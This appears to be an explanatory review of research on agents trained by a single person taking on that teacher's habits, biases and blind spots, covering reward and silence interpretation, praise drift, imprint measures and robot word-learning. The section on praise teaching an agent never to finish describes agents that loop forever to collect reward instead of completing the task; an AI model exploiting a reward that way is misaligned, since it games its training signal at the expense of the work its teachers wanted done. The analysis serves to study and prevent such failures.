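# How agents trained by one person take on that person's habits, biases and blind spots

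## Teachers, learners and what passes between them

In interactive training, a person responds to what an artificial agent does, and the agent changes in response. The agent can be a robot arm, a game-playing program or a language model. The person, called the teacher, may score its behaviour, show it what to do, correct it or talk to it. Companies that build large language models often gather feedback from a crowd of teachers, each of whom supplies a small share. Many other agents learn from one person or a handful of people, and they can take on some of their teachers' habits, biases and blind spots along with the task.

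In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) had people play a maze game with a learning agent. The maze was a tray mounted on a robot arm, with a ball, two obstacle walls and a hole. The person tilted the tray along one axis by remote control and the agent tilted it along the other, so neither could get the ball into the hole alone. Seven people each started with a copy of the same agent, which had had about 15 minutes of training, and played 80 rounds with it. The researchers then froze the agents, gave them all the same 1,265,625 combinations of ball position, speed and tilt, and compared their commands. Player P2's agent had changed most near the hole, where the starting agent was clumsy, and had kept much of its old behaviour around the walls. Player P6's agent showed the opposite pattern. P2 scored well with the agent they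 had trained, while P6 scored badly with theirs and did better with one trained by someone else.

Two things limit what we can conclude from this. The agent's reward came from the game, and the player taught only by playing alongside the agent. Each player also trained only one agent. Because this training involves random exploration, two agents from the same player would have differed too, and nobody measured by how much. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a design that avoids the second problem. Eight people rated clips of simulated robots, and the researchers fitted five separate models to each person's ratings and trained an agent on each model. The differences among one person's five agents show how much variation comes from chance alone.

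### How a teacher's signal reaches the agent

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) give the standard meanings of reinforcement learning and imitation learning in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect as much reward as it can. In imitation learning, it learns from a person's demonstrations, in the simplest case by treating every recorded action as an example to copy. A reward model is trained on human judgments to predict how a person would score an agent's output, so training can continue after the person stops giving judgments. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

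The teaching channel is the form the teacher's signal takes. The teacher can give a reward, which rates the agent's behaviour, or a comparison, which marks one of two behaviours as better. A demonstration is a full example, and a correction is a change to what the agent has just done. The last channel is speech, together with the context that teacher and agent share, such as the objects in front of them. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) points out that corrections and demonstrations carry more direct information about what to do than scores, but require more work from the teacher.

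Demonstrations also carry more of the person than scores do, because they include the teacher's way of moving, with any clumsiness in it, as well as the teacher's standards. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each taught an agent a bowling game only by scoring its behavior, and after 15 minutes every agent played at least as well as its trainer. An agent that simply copied its trainer would not normally surpass them.

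When people can choose how to teach, they mix several methods. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. The answers included feedback, corrections, demonstrations, information about the task and deliberately holding back. Holding back is hard for a learner to interpret, because a satisfied teacher and one who has looked away both stay silent. Teachers also differ in how readily they step in. In *I3L* (2026), three operators supervised a robot that was learning to hang up mugs, and in the first round their interventions took up 16, 35 and 16 percent of the work. Their different levels of experience may explain part of the gap.

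A teacher's feedback depends partly on how the learner has behaved so far. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog. The dog's third attempt was always the same middling performance. People tended to praise it if the earlier attempts had been bad and to punish it if those attempts had been middling or good. So when two teachers score the same action differently, the first thing to check is whether they had seen the same earlier behavior from the agent.

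### The four parts of a signal

Let x stand for a case: the situation, what the agent did in it, and whatever the agent did before that affects the judgment. The signal that teacher i gives on case x then has four parts:

signalᵢ(x) = target(x) + shared bias(x) + idiosyncrasyᵢ(x) + noise

- The *target* is the signal that would serve the intended purpose.
- *Shared bias* is a steady departure from the target that most teachers in a pool have in common.
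- *Idiosyncrasy* is a steady habit that makes one teacher's signals differ from those of other competent teachers.
- *Noise* is variation that does not repeat, and so averages out with more data.

A *blind spot* is a kind of error that the teacher cannot see or never checks for. It counts as idiosyncrasy if only this teacher has it and as shared bias if the whole pool of teachers does, so it needs no separate term.

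*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses a formula of this kind for people who vote on pairs of answers from a language model. Each voter perceives an answer's reward as its true reward, plus a personal bias θₖ if the answer has some attribute, such as being long. This bias is the sum of the pool's average bias and the voter's own deviation from it. The votes are noisy because the perceived rewards determine only the probability of each vote.

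Asking a teacher to judge the same cases twice separates habit from noise. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, had listeners rate 84 recorded voices on a nine-point scale, then rate them again. A disagreement between listeners counts as habit if it recurs in the second round and as noise if it doesn't. For traits such as trustworthiness and friendliness, listeners' personal taste accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as their shared taste.

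Separating the target from the shared bias is harder, and signals alone are not enough to do it. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for votes by showing that adding the same amount to every voter's bias, and subtracting it from the true reward of answers with the attribute, leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The votes can therefore be used to work out how voters' biases differ, but not the level they share. Someone has to supply the target from outside, by measuring the task's result or by deciding what the agent is for.

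Whether a bias counts as shared also depends on which teachers are compared. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, cite a study in which people without a robotics background taught a robot by keyboard quite differently from roboticists. Comparing roboticists only with one another would not reveal the bias in how they teach, because they all share it, but adding teachers from outside the field would reveal it as a difference.

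### Four teachers

*The teacher who praises everything.* If this teacher adds about the same amount to every signal, the habit is an idiosyncrasy that does not depend on x. Lavan and Sutherland treat such overall levels with caution, because a listener who gives high marks may really like the voices or may just favour the top of the scale. The added amount cancels out when the teacher compares two options, but it stays in a reward, so an agent that earns a little praise at every step may learn to prolong the task. Identical praise every time is worse, because the signal no longer varies with the target, and a thousand such signals hold no more information about the task than one.

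A teacher who always approaches an object from the left may be showing a personal habit, a bias shared by all demonstrators, or the correct way to do the task. One teacher's demonstrations look the same in all three cases. Approaching from the left is the target behaviour if the handle is on the left, and a shared bias if every demonstrator does it because the table stands against a wall. Operators do have personal habits. In *TRIP-Bag* (2026), people steered two robot arms to split an egg, and each person brought the arms together in a distinct zone, though the surroundings and settings were identical. But one person's zone moved when the equipment stood at a different height and changed that person's posture, so a habit can be stable in one setup and change in another.

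A teacher's habit can also look like random noise. Operators act on the cues they can see, and *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) notes that consistent demonstrations can look inconsistent to a policy whose input lacks those cues. For example, if a teacher goes left only when the handle points left, but the robot's camera is too coarse to show the handle, the teacher will appear in the robot's data to switch sides for no reason.

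A teacher who misclicks at random adds noise to the feedback. If the teacher's finger always strays to the same neighbouring button, the error is a habit. In the simulations of *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), advice that was right 95 percent of the time worked about as well as perfect advice, while advice that was right 80 percent of the time left the learner about where it would have been with no advice. Random errors also shrink the measured difference between behaviours. If one press in ten is wrong, behaviour that the teacher always approves of gets 90 percent approval and behaviour that the teacher never approves of gets 10 percent. With more data, the agent can learn which behaviour the teacher prefers, but it can't learn the full size of the difference unless someone knows the error rate.

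Suppose a teacher cannot see behind a robot, and the robot's elbow knocks over a cup there. The target for that case drops, but the teacher's signal stays as high as if nothing had happened. This blind spot is individual if a second teacher on the other side of the room would object, and shared if all the teachers watch through the same front camera. Asking the same teacher again does not help, because the second answer will match the first, and a test based on repetition would therefore rate the teacher as perfectly reliable.

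### Why more data from the same teacher shrinks only the noise

If one teacher gives n signals on the same case, their average contains the target, the shared bias and the idiosyncrasy at full size, because these are the same in every signal. Only the noise varies, and if it is independent across signals with standard deviation σ, averaging reduces its standard deviation to σ/√n.

In an invented example, the right score is 6, the pool as a whole is too generous by 1, and this teacher is harsher than the pool by 2, with noise of standard deviation 3. The average of the teacher's signals therefore approaches 5. It is typically within 1 point of 5 after 9 signals, and within a tenth of a point after 900. By then the correct score of 6 looks ruled out, though it looked quite possible after 9 signals.

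Something similar happens with real annotators. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote down their reasons. A classifier identified the annotator correctly 57 percent of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96 percent of the time from the average of 50 annotations by one person. Averaging removed the content of the individual sentences and kept the person's habits.

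Training can even amplify a steady bias. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 voters with a planted preference for answers signed with a woman's name. With the average planted bias, a voter choosing between otherwise equal answers would pick the one with the woman's name about 73 percent of the time. A language model that started from an even split chose such names 96 percent of the time after being trained on these votes by a standard method. The amplification is hard to predict, though. In votes from real annotators, long answers and formatted answers were about equally popular, but the same method clearly lengthened a small model's answers while barely changing how often it used formatting.

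Their mathematics also shows why a single teacher is a special case. A model trained on a pool's votes never sees who cast which vote, so it cannot reproduce the voters' individual deviations, only the bias they have on average. With a pool of one, the average is that one person. Shared bias and idiosyncrasy then reach the agent together, and nothing in the data marks where one ends and the other begins. (Adding teachers shrinks the idiosyncratic part and leaves the shared part alone.)

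Teachers also change during training. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined scores that 50 people had given learning agents in real time for an earlier project, *GUIDE* (2024). The same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour from the same agent. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, with people praising clumsy behaviour early on but not later. Such drift differs from a fixed habit, and unlike noise, it does not average out with another hour of data, because the teacher's standards have changed somewhat by then.

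### What counts as an imprint

An agent's *imprint* is the part of its behaviour that depends on which teacher trained it. The word "imprinting" comes from the study of young animals, but when applied to trained agents it does not imply a critical period or an irreversible effect.

To measure an imprint, collect cases on which the teachers differ and compute:

imprintᵢ = agreement of agent i with teacher i − average agreement of agent i with the other teachers

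The imprint calculation has to leave out cases on which all the teachers agree, because those cases can't show which teacher trained the agent. If two teachers disagree on ten cases, and the agent sides with its own teacher on eight and with the other on two, its imprint is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An imprint of zero means the agent resembles its own teacher no more than it resembles any other.

The starting agent may already resemble one of the teachers, so it helps to run the same comparison on copies trained by other people. In their language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each annotator's work and had a classifier judge how much each copy's output looked like a given annotator's. Their score is the lead of the annotator's own copy over the other copies, divided by the lead of the annotator's real work over those copies. A score of 0 means the copy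 resembles the annotator no more than the other copies do, and 1 means it is as recognizable as the annotator. One small model scored about 0 when given only an annotator's number and no examples, and 0.86 after fine-tuning. An imprint that is clear across a batch of outputs can still be very hard to detect in a single one. When a second language model saw one output at a time and had to pick the annotator it most resembled, it chose correctly only 30 percent of the time, barely above chance.

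An agent's imprint is different from how well it was taught. In GUIDE, people who did better on cognitive tests trained agents that performed better, but performance scores don't measure imprint, because two agents can earn the same score in different ways. The maze experiment doesn't meet the definition either, because it compared agents with one another and did not test whether each agreed with its own teacher. The imprint measure counts only disagreements between teachers, so it misses whatever they have in common, and an agent with an imprint of zero can still have all the faults they share.

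Personalization deliberately fits an agent to one user's preferences, so some of the agreement between them is intended. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) gives the example of people who show a robot arm how to make their favourite dinners. The robot's new behaviour reveals their habits and style, as well as their taste in food, to anyone who runs the policy. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish fidelity to a person's past behaviour from that person's satisfaction with the result. A user may want the robot to copy the recipe but not the way they hold the knife. The agreement score counts both, so anyone evaluating a personalized agent first has to find out which behaviours the user wants it to copy.

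## Training by reward and punishment from one person

Training by reward and punishment repeats three steps. The agent acts. The teacher sends a positive signal, a negative signal or nothing. A learning rule then makes that action more or less likely in future. The teacher has to recognize good behaviour but doesn't have to perform or program it.

People react late, so someone has to decide in advance which action a button press refers to. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* puts the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that work chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so a press could arrive 6 to 24 actions after the one the teacher meant. The program credited the action six steps back and gave a shrinking share to earlier ones. If a teacher is always slower than the program expects, too much credit goes to actions that came after the intended one, and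 more training does not correct this.

The designer also has to decide what the signal stands for. There are four common readings, and each assumes something different about the teacher.

| What a signal stands for | What the agent does | What the rule assumes about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| An amount of reward to collect | Seeks the largest total, now and later | Doing the task properly earns the largest total |
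| A score for one action | Picks the action with the highest predicted score | Scores given at different times are comparable |
| Evidence that an action is right or wrong | Picks the action most likely to be right | The teacher makes mistakes and stays silent at rates the program knows or can work out |
| A comment on whether the agent is improving | Repeats praised actions more often | Praise shrinks once good behaviour is routine |

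A teacher who does not reward and punish the way the program assumes still changes the agent, but not as intended. Different teachers depart from the program's assumptions in different ways, so the same program can produce different agents.

### How people use the reward button

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. She learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. The teachers dragged the mouse up or down to send any value from −1 to 1, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described all these messages as feedback and said that the teachers could not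 tell Sophie what to do.

Many people still used rewards to tell Sophie what to pick up next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, when Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved praise. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards for the object Sophie had just used. The program couldn't interpret a reward for a future action, so it treated these rewards as judgments on what had already happened. If Sophie had just turned the wrong way, a hint about the bowl would have rewarded the wrong turn.

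The teachers also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8 percent). Most favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. The teachers also rewarded her more often as training went on, which suits Q-learning poorly because the algorithm benefits most from early rewards.

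Despite these habits, 17 of the 18 people succeeded in teaching Sophie the task. Thomaz and colleagues recorded how people taught, but did not test whether Sophie turned out differently with a generous teacher than with a strict one. As a remedy, they proposed giving people separate controls for guidance and encouragement. According to Cederborg, Grover and colleagues in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Thomaz and Breazeal later found that people used the reward signal less for encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

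### How praise can teach an agent never to finish

Suppose a teacher gives +1 at every step and reaching the goal ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. An agent that treats praise as reward to collect values a course of action by adding up the rewards it expects, with later rewards counting for less:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, walking in circles forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Reaching the goal in five steps is worth only 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 4.9, because the praise stops at the goal, so the agent learns to walk in circles.

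The teacher could try to fix this with extra praise for the final step, but that praise would have to be worth more than γ/(1 − γ):

| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Value of finishing in five steps | Extra praise needed at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | any |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.05 | more than 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.10 | more than 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.90 | more than 99 |

With a discount factor of 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward, so it has no incentive to loop, but it also has no incentive to finish. To guide it to the end, the teacher has to praise the right steps more than the wrong ones, and this teacher praises all steps equally.

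In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested whether real teachers cause this problem. They first examined records from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more praise than punishment in total, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris players gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

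For the car task, they built a reward model from each of 19 people's recorded feedback and trained new agents on it with different discount factors. The agents did as badly as possible on all 19 models with a discount factor of 1, and on 18 with a discount factor of 0.99. However, the 19 people had been teaching agents with a discount factor of 0, and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently.

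A second experiment removed that doubt by having people train agents live, each with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent had to cross a 30-cell maze, which took at least 19 moves. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 people's reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with more praise than punishment. This was true even of half the models from people who had mostly punished.

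The result also depended on the teacher's ratio of praise to punishment. At each discount factor, everyone whose agent never reached the goal had a higher ratio than anyone whose agent did. The ratio separating the two groups was lower at higher discount factors. Part of this pattern may come from teachers adjusting to their agents. One person noticed that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked.

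Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start, and the rewards that followed still counted. In the example above, looping and finishing would now both be worth 100, and any extra praise at the goal would make finishing worth more. In this version, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 did about as well as short-sighted ones.

The far-sighted agents also adapted better when the researchers blocked the usual route. Of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, while none of those with a discount factor below 0.9 did. A far-sighted agent can learn where the teacher wanted it to go, but a short-sighted one learns which steps the teacher approved of, so it depends more on the teacher's own route.

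The change of task solved only part of the problem. The maze was small enough for the program to keep recalculating the value of every cell, but in larger tasks an agent usually updates mainly the situations close to its current one. When the researchers imposed this limit in the maze, performance dropped again, probably because praise made familiar cells look better than unvisited ones.

### What silence means

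Teachers often give no signal at all. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from the four sides of the screen. They sorted the training sessions by whether the person usually responded to correct actions and whether the person usually responded to wrong ones:

- In 125 sessions, people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones.
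- In 93, they usually responded to both.
- In 6, they mostly punished wrong actions and ignored correct ones.
- In 3, they rarely responded to anything.

These proportions depend on who the teachers are. The researchers had recruited some of them from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. When paid online workers trained the same dog, they used both reward and punishment in 85 percent of sessions. Most people kept to one approach within a session, so the approach is a habit rather than random variation.

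The researchers' algorithm, SABL, treats every response as evidence about which action is correct. It uses three rates: how often the teacher misjudges an action, how often the teacher stays silent after an action that seems right to them, and how often they stay silent after one that seems wrong. Suppose a teacher misjudges 5 percent of actions, and stays silent after 10 percent of those that seem right and 90 percent of those that seem wrong. The chance of silence is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a correct action, and 0.86 after a wrong one.

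Suppose the dog can run in four directions, each equally likely to be correct. It runs left and the teacher does nothing. With this teacher, that silence lowers the chance that left was correct from 25 percent to about 5 percent. With a teacher who had the opposite habit, it would raise the chance to about 67 percent. A program that wrongly assumes the second habit will take silence as approval and keep repeating a mistake.

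A second version, I-SABL, works out the teacher's habit during training. Clear praise or punishment soon shows the correct action in some situations, and the program can then check how often the teacher was silent after right and wrong actions there. It uses those rates to interpret silence in other situations, revises its guesses about the correct actions, and repeats the process until the guesses stop changing.

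In the first study with volunteers, SABL ignored the trainer's silence. It learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions, against 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. In the second study, I-SABL, which interprets silence, learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, against 23 percent for SABL. Only 26 people completed any training in the second study, and most of them favoured reward over punishment, which is when interpreting silence helps.

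The comparison was cleaner with simulated teachers. The table shows the average number of steps the agent took to identify the behaviour its teacher wanted, in a grid with 192 possibilities.

| Teacher's habit | Program infers the habit | Program ignores silence | Program is told the right habit | Program assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
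| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | 51 | failed in most runs |

When the simulated teacher responded to nearly everything, inferring the habit had no noticeable downside. But the method assumes the habit stays fixed. One volunteer at first rewarded every correct action and later rewarded only some at random, so silence gradually stopped meaning disapproval.

Cederborg and colleagues reached a different conclusion about silence. They showed 26 people the same videos of the game Pac-Man and asked them to mark actions as correct or bad. On average, people stayed silent for 30 percent of the actions. A learning program did better when it treated silence as approval, even when the judgments came from people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

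This doesn't show that silence generally means approval, because the play in the videos was much better than random. A program that marked every action in them as good also beat one that marked every action as bad. Reading silence as approval will tend to work when the agent is already competent, because most of its actions deserve approval, and will tend to fail when the agent is a beginner and the teacher only gives rewards. Anyone about to train an agent can find out which case applies by showing the teacher a few clips with known right answers and counting the silences after good and bad actions.

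### Praise that depends on how good the agent already is

People judge an action partly by what the agent did before, as the virtual-dog experiment in the previous section showed. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of the same middling attempt received an average score of 9.8 after bad attempts, −18.3 after middling ones and −10.8 after good ones. Under a rule that assumes a fixed score for each action, these differences have to count as inconsistency.

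COACH, the algorithm that *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduces, treats it as information. It takes feedback to be an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better that action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent currently does

Suppose going through the flower bed is worth 0, a detour around it 5 and the shortest clean route 10. The teacher praises a dog that usually tramples the flowers for taking the detour, which has an advantage of 5, but scolds a dog that usually takes the shortest clean route for the same detour, because its advantage is then −5. Once a dog always takes the shortest clean route, that route's advantage is 0 and the teacher can stop praising it.

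After each action, COACH adjusts the numbers θ that control the agent's policy:

change in θ = α × f × (∇π / π)

Here f is the teacher's feedback, α is the size of the learning step, and π is the probability that the agent would choose that action. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the other way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π keeps common actions from gaining an advantage just because they come up more often.

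If the teacher praises everything, f is always 1 and the adjustments cancel on average, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. Each reward still makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done, so chance can decide which behaviour it settles into.

When a teacher's praise fades, an agent that learns by predicting the teacher's scores can abandon a correct action. The researchers demonstrated this with TAMER, the method that Deep TAMER built on. They used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the teacher rewarded it once. The robot then moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts and lowered the predicted score for staying below the score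 for moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

Some teachers do cut back on praise in this way. Cederborg and colleagues note that users of Cobot, a chat-room agent, stopped rewarding it once it seemed to have learned. Sophie's teachers did the opposite, so neither pattern is safe to assume. COACH learned five behaviours on the real robot in under two minutes each, but the only teacher was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked. The experiment doesn't show how well COACH works with the habits of ordinary teachers.

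### Teachers who know only one way to do the task

A teacher can be consistent and skilled and still know only one solution. Cederborg and colleagues compared their 26 volunteers with a program that had learned one winning way to play Pac-Man. The program marked an action as bad if its own strategy would have chosen a different one. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards.

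| Source of the judgments | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The program's judgments helped, but people's helped more. When the researchers looked at individual judgments, they found that the program rejected moves that belonged to other ways of winning, while people could approve of several good strategies.

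*Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, whose simulations of imperfect advice were described in the previous section, also varied what the teacher knew. The teachers were artificial agents that suggested actions instead of rewarding them. The task was to wipe a table with a sponge while moving a cup out of the way, by either a shorter or a longer path. A hundred agents first learned the task alone. From these the researchers picked a specialist that nearly always took the shorter path, and a generalist that had practised both paths about equally. The specialist earned more reward when it did the task itself.

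The generalist and the specialist then each advised 100 new learners on about a quarter of their actions. Learners with the generalist improved faster and earned more, while those with the specialist did only slightly better than agents with no teacher.

The researchers also counted how often each learner visited each of the 53 possible situations. These counts varied widely among the specialist's learners, while the generalist's learners were much more alike. The specialist had never visited some of the situations, and its advice there was of little use. So a gap in a teacher's knowledge can lead to unusually large differences between that teacher's learners instead of a habit they all share. The comparison used only one specialist and one generalist, so the size of the effect could change with other teachers.

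The researchers recommend choosing a teacher by how evenly its experience covers the task, as well as by its score. A learner can also protect itself by ignoring some of the advice. When much of the advice was wrong, learners that followed only a quarter of it did better than those that followed all of it. Following a quarter was still enough to do much better than learning alone when the advice was always right.

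### Agents trained by different people

The largest comparisons of human teachers come from related projects. In *CREW* (2024), 50 people took cognitive tests and then trained agents by scoring them in real time. In a treasure-finding game, people who did better on some of the tests, including one of mental rotation, trained better agents. *GUIDE* found a similar link with a different learning rule, so the difference between teachers does not seem to be specific to one algorithm.

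Ji and Chen used the feedback from GUIDE to study what happens after the teacher leaves. They replaced each teacher with a reward model of that person's scores, and the agents trained for another 15 minutes in a bowling game and another 50 in the treasure game and a game of hide-and-seek. Because people's standards drift, Ji and Chen trained the model on comparisons between scores rather than on the scores themselves. They compared scores only within stretches of about five seconds, during which a person's standards probably stay the same. Ten scores in a stretch give 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5 percent of the scale counts as a tie.

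For the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores, this method beat direct prediction of scores in all three games, but across all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. Comparing nearby scores can correct for a teacher whose standards change slowly, but not for one whose feedback is inconsistent from one moment to the next. Combining the 50 people's models made the results depend less on who the teacher was.

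Comparisons cancel out a teacher's general level of generosity, so they do not determine the overall level of the reward model's scores. The designer still has to set that level, because in a task that ends at the goal, whether an agent gets more total reward by looping than by finishing depends on it.

None of these projects measured what the agents took on from the people who trained them. The maze experiment by Shafti and colleagues came a little closer to doing so. Players generally did better with an unfamiliar agent the more its behaviour resembled that of their own agent.

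## Robots that learn words from one tutor

Developmental robotics builds machines that learn somewhat as infants do, often to test theories about infants. Its word-learning experiments show unusually clearly what one person passes on to an agent, because the robot starts with no words and can only learn them from its teacher, whom researchers call a "tutor". It starts again with no words for each new tutor. A language model has already learned from the writing of a huge number of people, so Chen and colleagues had to measure each annotator's influence by comparison with copies trained on other people's data.

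For the same reason, finding that such a robot ends up with its tutor's vocabulary proves little. The experiments are more useful for showing which of the tutor's words the robot picks up and how the tutor's other habits affect this.

Many of these experiments belonged to a European project called ITALK. Its main robot was the iCub, a humanoid the size of a toddler (Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2014, *The ITALK Project*). *Embodied Language Learning and Cognitive Bootstrapping* (Lyon, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2016) lists among the project's design principles that what a robot learns depends on how often it experiences something. A robot built this way is sensitive to whatever its tutor says most, whether or not the tutor meant to teach it.

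### How DeeChee learned to say words

Lyon, Nehaniv and Saunders (2012), in *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*, had 34 people each teach an iCub robot named DeeChee in two four-minute sessions. Most were university administrators or PhD students from other fields. Each person sat across a table from the robot, and on the table were blocks showing coloured shapes. The researchers asked them to teach DeeChee the names of the shapes and colours as if it were a small child. DeeChee kept what it had learned from the first session to the second, but started afresh with each new person.

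DeeChee learned only the sounds of words, not their meanings. The tutor and the robot took turns of four seconds each:

1. The tutor speaks. A speech recognizer turns the speech into a string of sounds with no gaps between words.
2. The program finds every syllable that the string could contain and adds one to the count for each. "A red box" yields *red* and *box*, but also *re*, *ed*, *bo* and *ox*.
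3. The robot babbles. For each syllable, it picks one of four types at random, such as consonant-vowel or consonant-vowel-consonant. It then picks a syllable of that type in proportion to the counts. If three syllables have counts of 1, 3 and 6, their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.
4. If the tutor hears a word in the babble, they may say something like "well done" or "good". When the recognizer detects this praise, the program picks one consonant-vowel-consonant syllable from what the robot has just said, favouring those the tutor has used often and recently. It stores that syllable in the lexicon, the robot's list of learned words.
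5. From then on, each word in the lexicon is an option alongside the four syllable types.

Praise has a much stronger effect than repetition. Suppose "red" makes up a tenth of the consonant-vowel-consonant counts. Before any praise, it accounts for 1/4 × 1/10 = 2.5 percent of the robot's syllables. Once praise makes it the first word in the lexicon, it is one of five options and accounts for at least 20 percent. To get the same result without praise, the tutor would have to say "red" until it made up 80 percent of the counts for its type.

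The program also limited what a tutor could teach. It stored only single syllables that began and ended with a consonant, which covered 20 of the 24 target words that tutors used. Tutors chose their own names for the shapes, so one tutor said "ring" where another said "circle". A robot could store "ring", but it could store at most part of "circle", however often its tutor said the word.

### What the tutors said and what they praised

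The tutors spoke between 83 and 876 words each, and used between 7 and 145 different words. Robots did not reliably learn more from tutors who talked more. One robot uttered five target words after its tutor spoke 189 words, 20 of them different, while another uttered only one after its tutor spoke 681 words, 145 of them different. A varied vocabulary spreads the counts over more syllables, so each target word comes up less often, but this explains only a little of the difference between tutors. Across the 27 tutors whose robots ran the same program, the correlation between the number of different words a tutor used and the number of target words the robot uttered was about −0.36.

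One tutor found shapes and colours boring and gave the robot DeeChee a history lesson on the fall of Constantinople instead. DeeChee uttered only one proper word. It had no way to tell that the tutor had strayed from the task, and counted the syllables of the lecture as it would have counted those of "red" and "green".

The researchers ran the experiment in five rounds. Between rounds, they changed the program or the instructions, mainly to help tutors notice words in the babble.

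| Round | What was different | Tutors | Target words uttered | Target words learned | Non-words learned | Other words learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detailed instructions | 7 | 22 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | A filter removed syllables unlikely to be words | 7 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Simpler instructions that did not mention praise | 6 | 14 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | Instructions to praise words | 7 | 18 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
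| 5 | A single request to listen and praise words | 7 | 17 | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| All | | 34 | 79 | 25 | 55 | 22 |

"Other words" are real words the tutors were not trying to teach, such as "this" and "that". The rounds were too small to show whether the simpler instructions helped. The filter did harm, because it removed more than half of the target words the recognizer had identified correctly.

The robots uttered 79 target words but learned only 25. In four of the other 54 cases, the tutor praised the word but the program stored a different syllable. The tutors missed the other 50. Listening for a word in a stream of nonsense is hard, and in the first two rounds the tutors also had to watch the robot's face to know when to speak.

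Lyon and colleagues calculated how the robots would have done if every target word they said had earned praise. They used a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a robot misses words or learns wrong ones. The rounds scored between 0.21 and 0.38 with the tutors' real praise, and would have scored between 0.64 and 0.80 with perfect praise. The second range is too high because it includes only words that a robot managed to say, so no words could be counted as missed. Even so, much of the loss came after the robot had said the right word.

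A few other tutors made the opposite mistake and praised DeeChee whatever it said, one of them ten times in the first four minutes. Each "well done" after babble that contained no words could permanently add a meaningless syllable to its lexicon.

### Separating the tutor's habits from the recognizer's errors

More than half of what the robots learned was not words, and the tutors were only partly responsible. The program could join neighbouring words, so that "can you see" produced the syllable *yus*. The recognizer also misheard many words. For the three target words that each tutor said most, it was right on average 45 percent of the time in the third round, 49 percent in the fourth and 61 percent in the fifth. Noisy fans in the small room may have lowered its accuracy.

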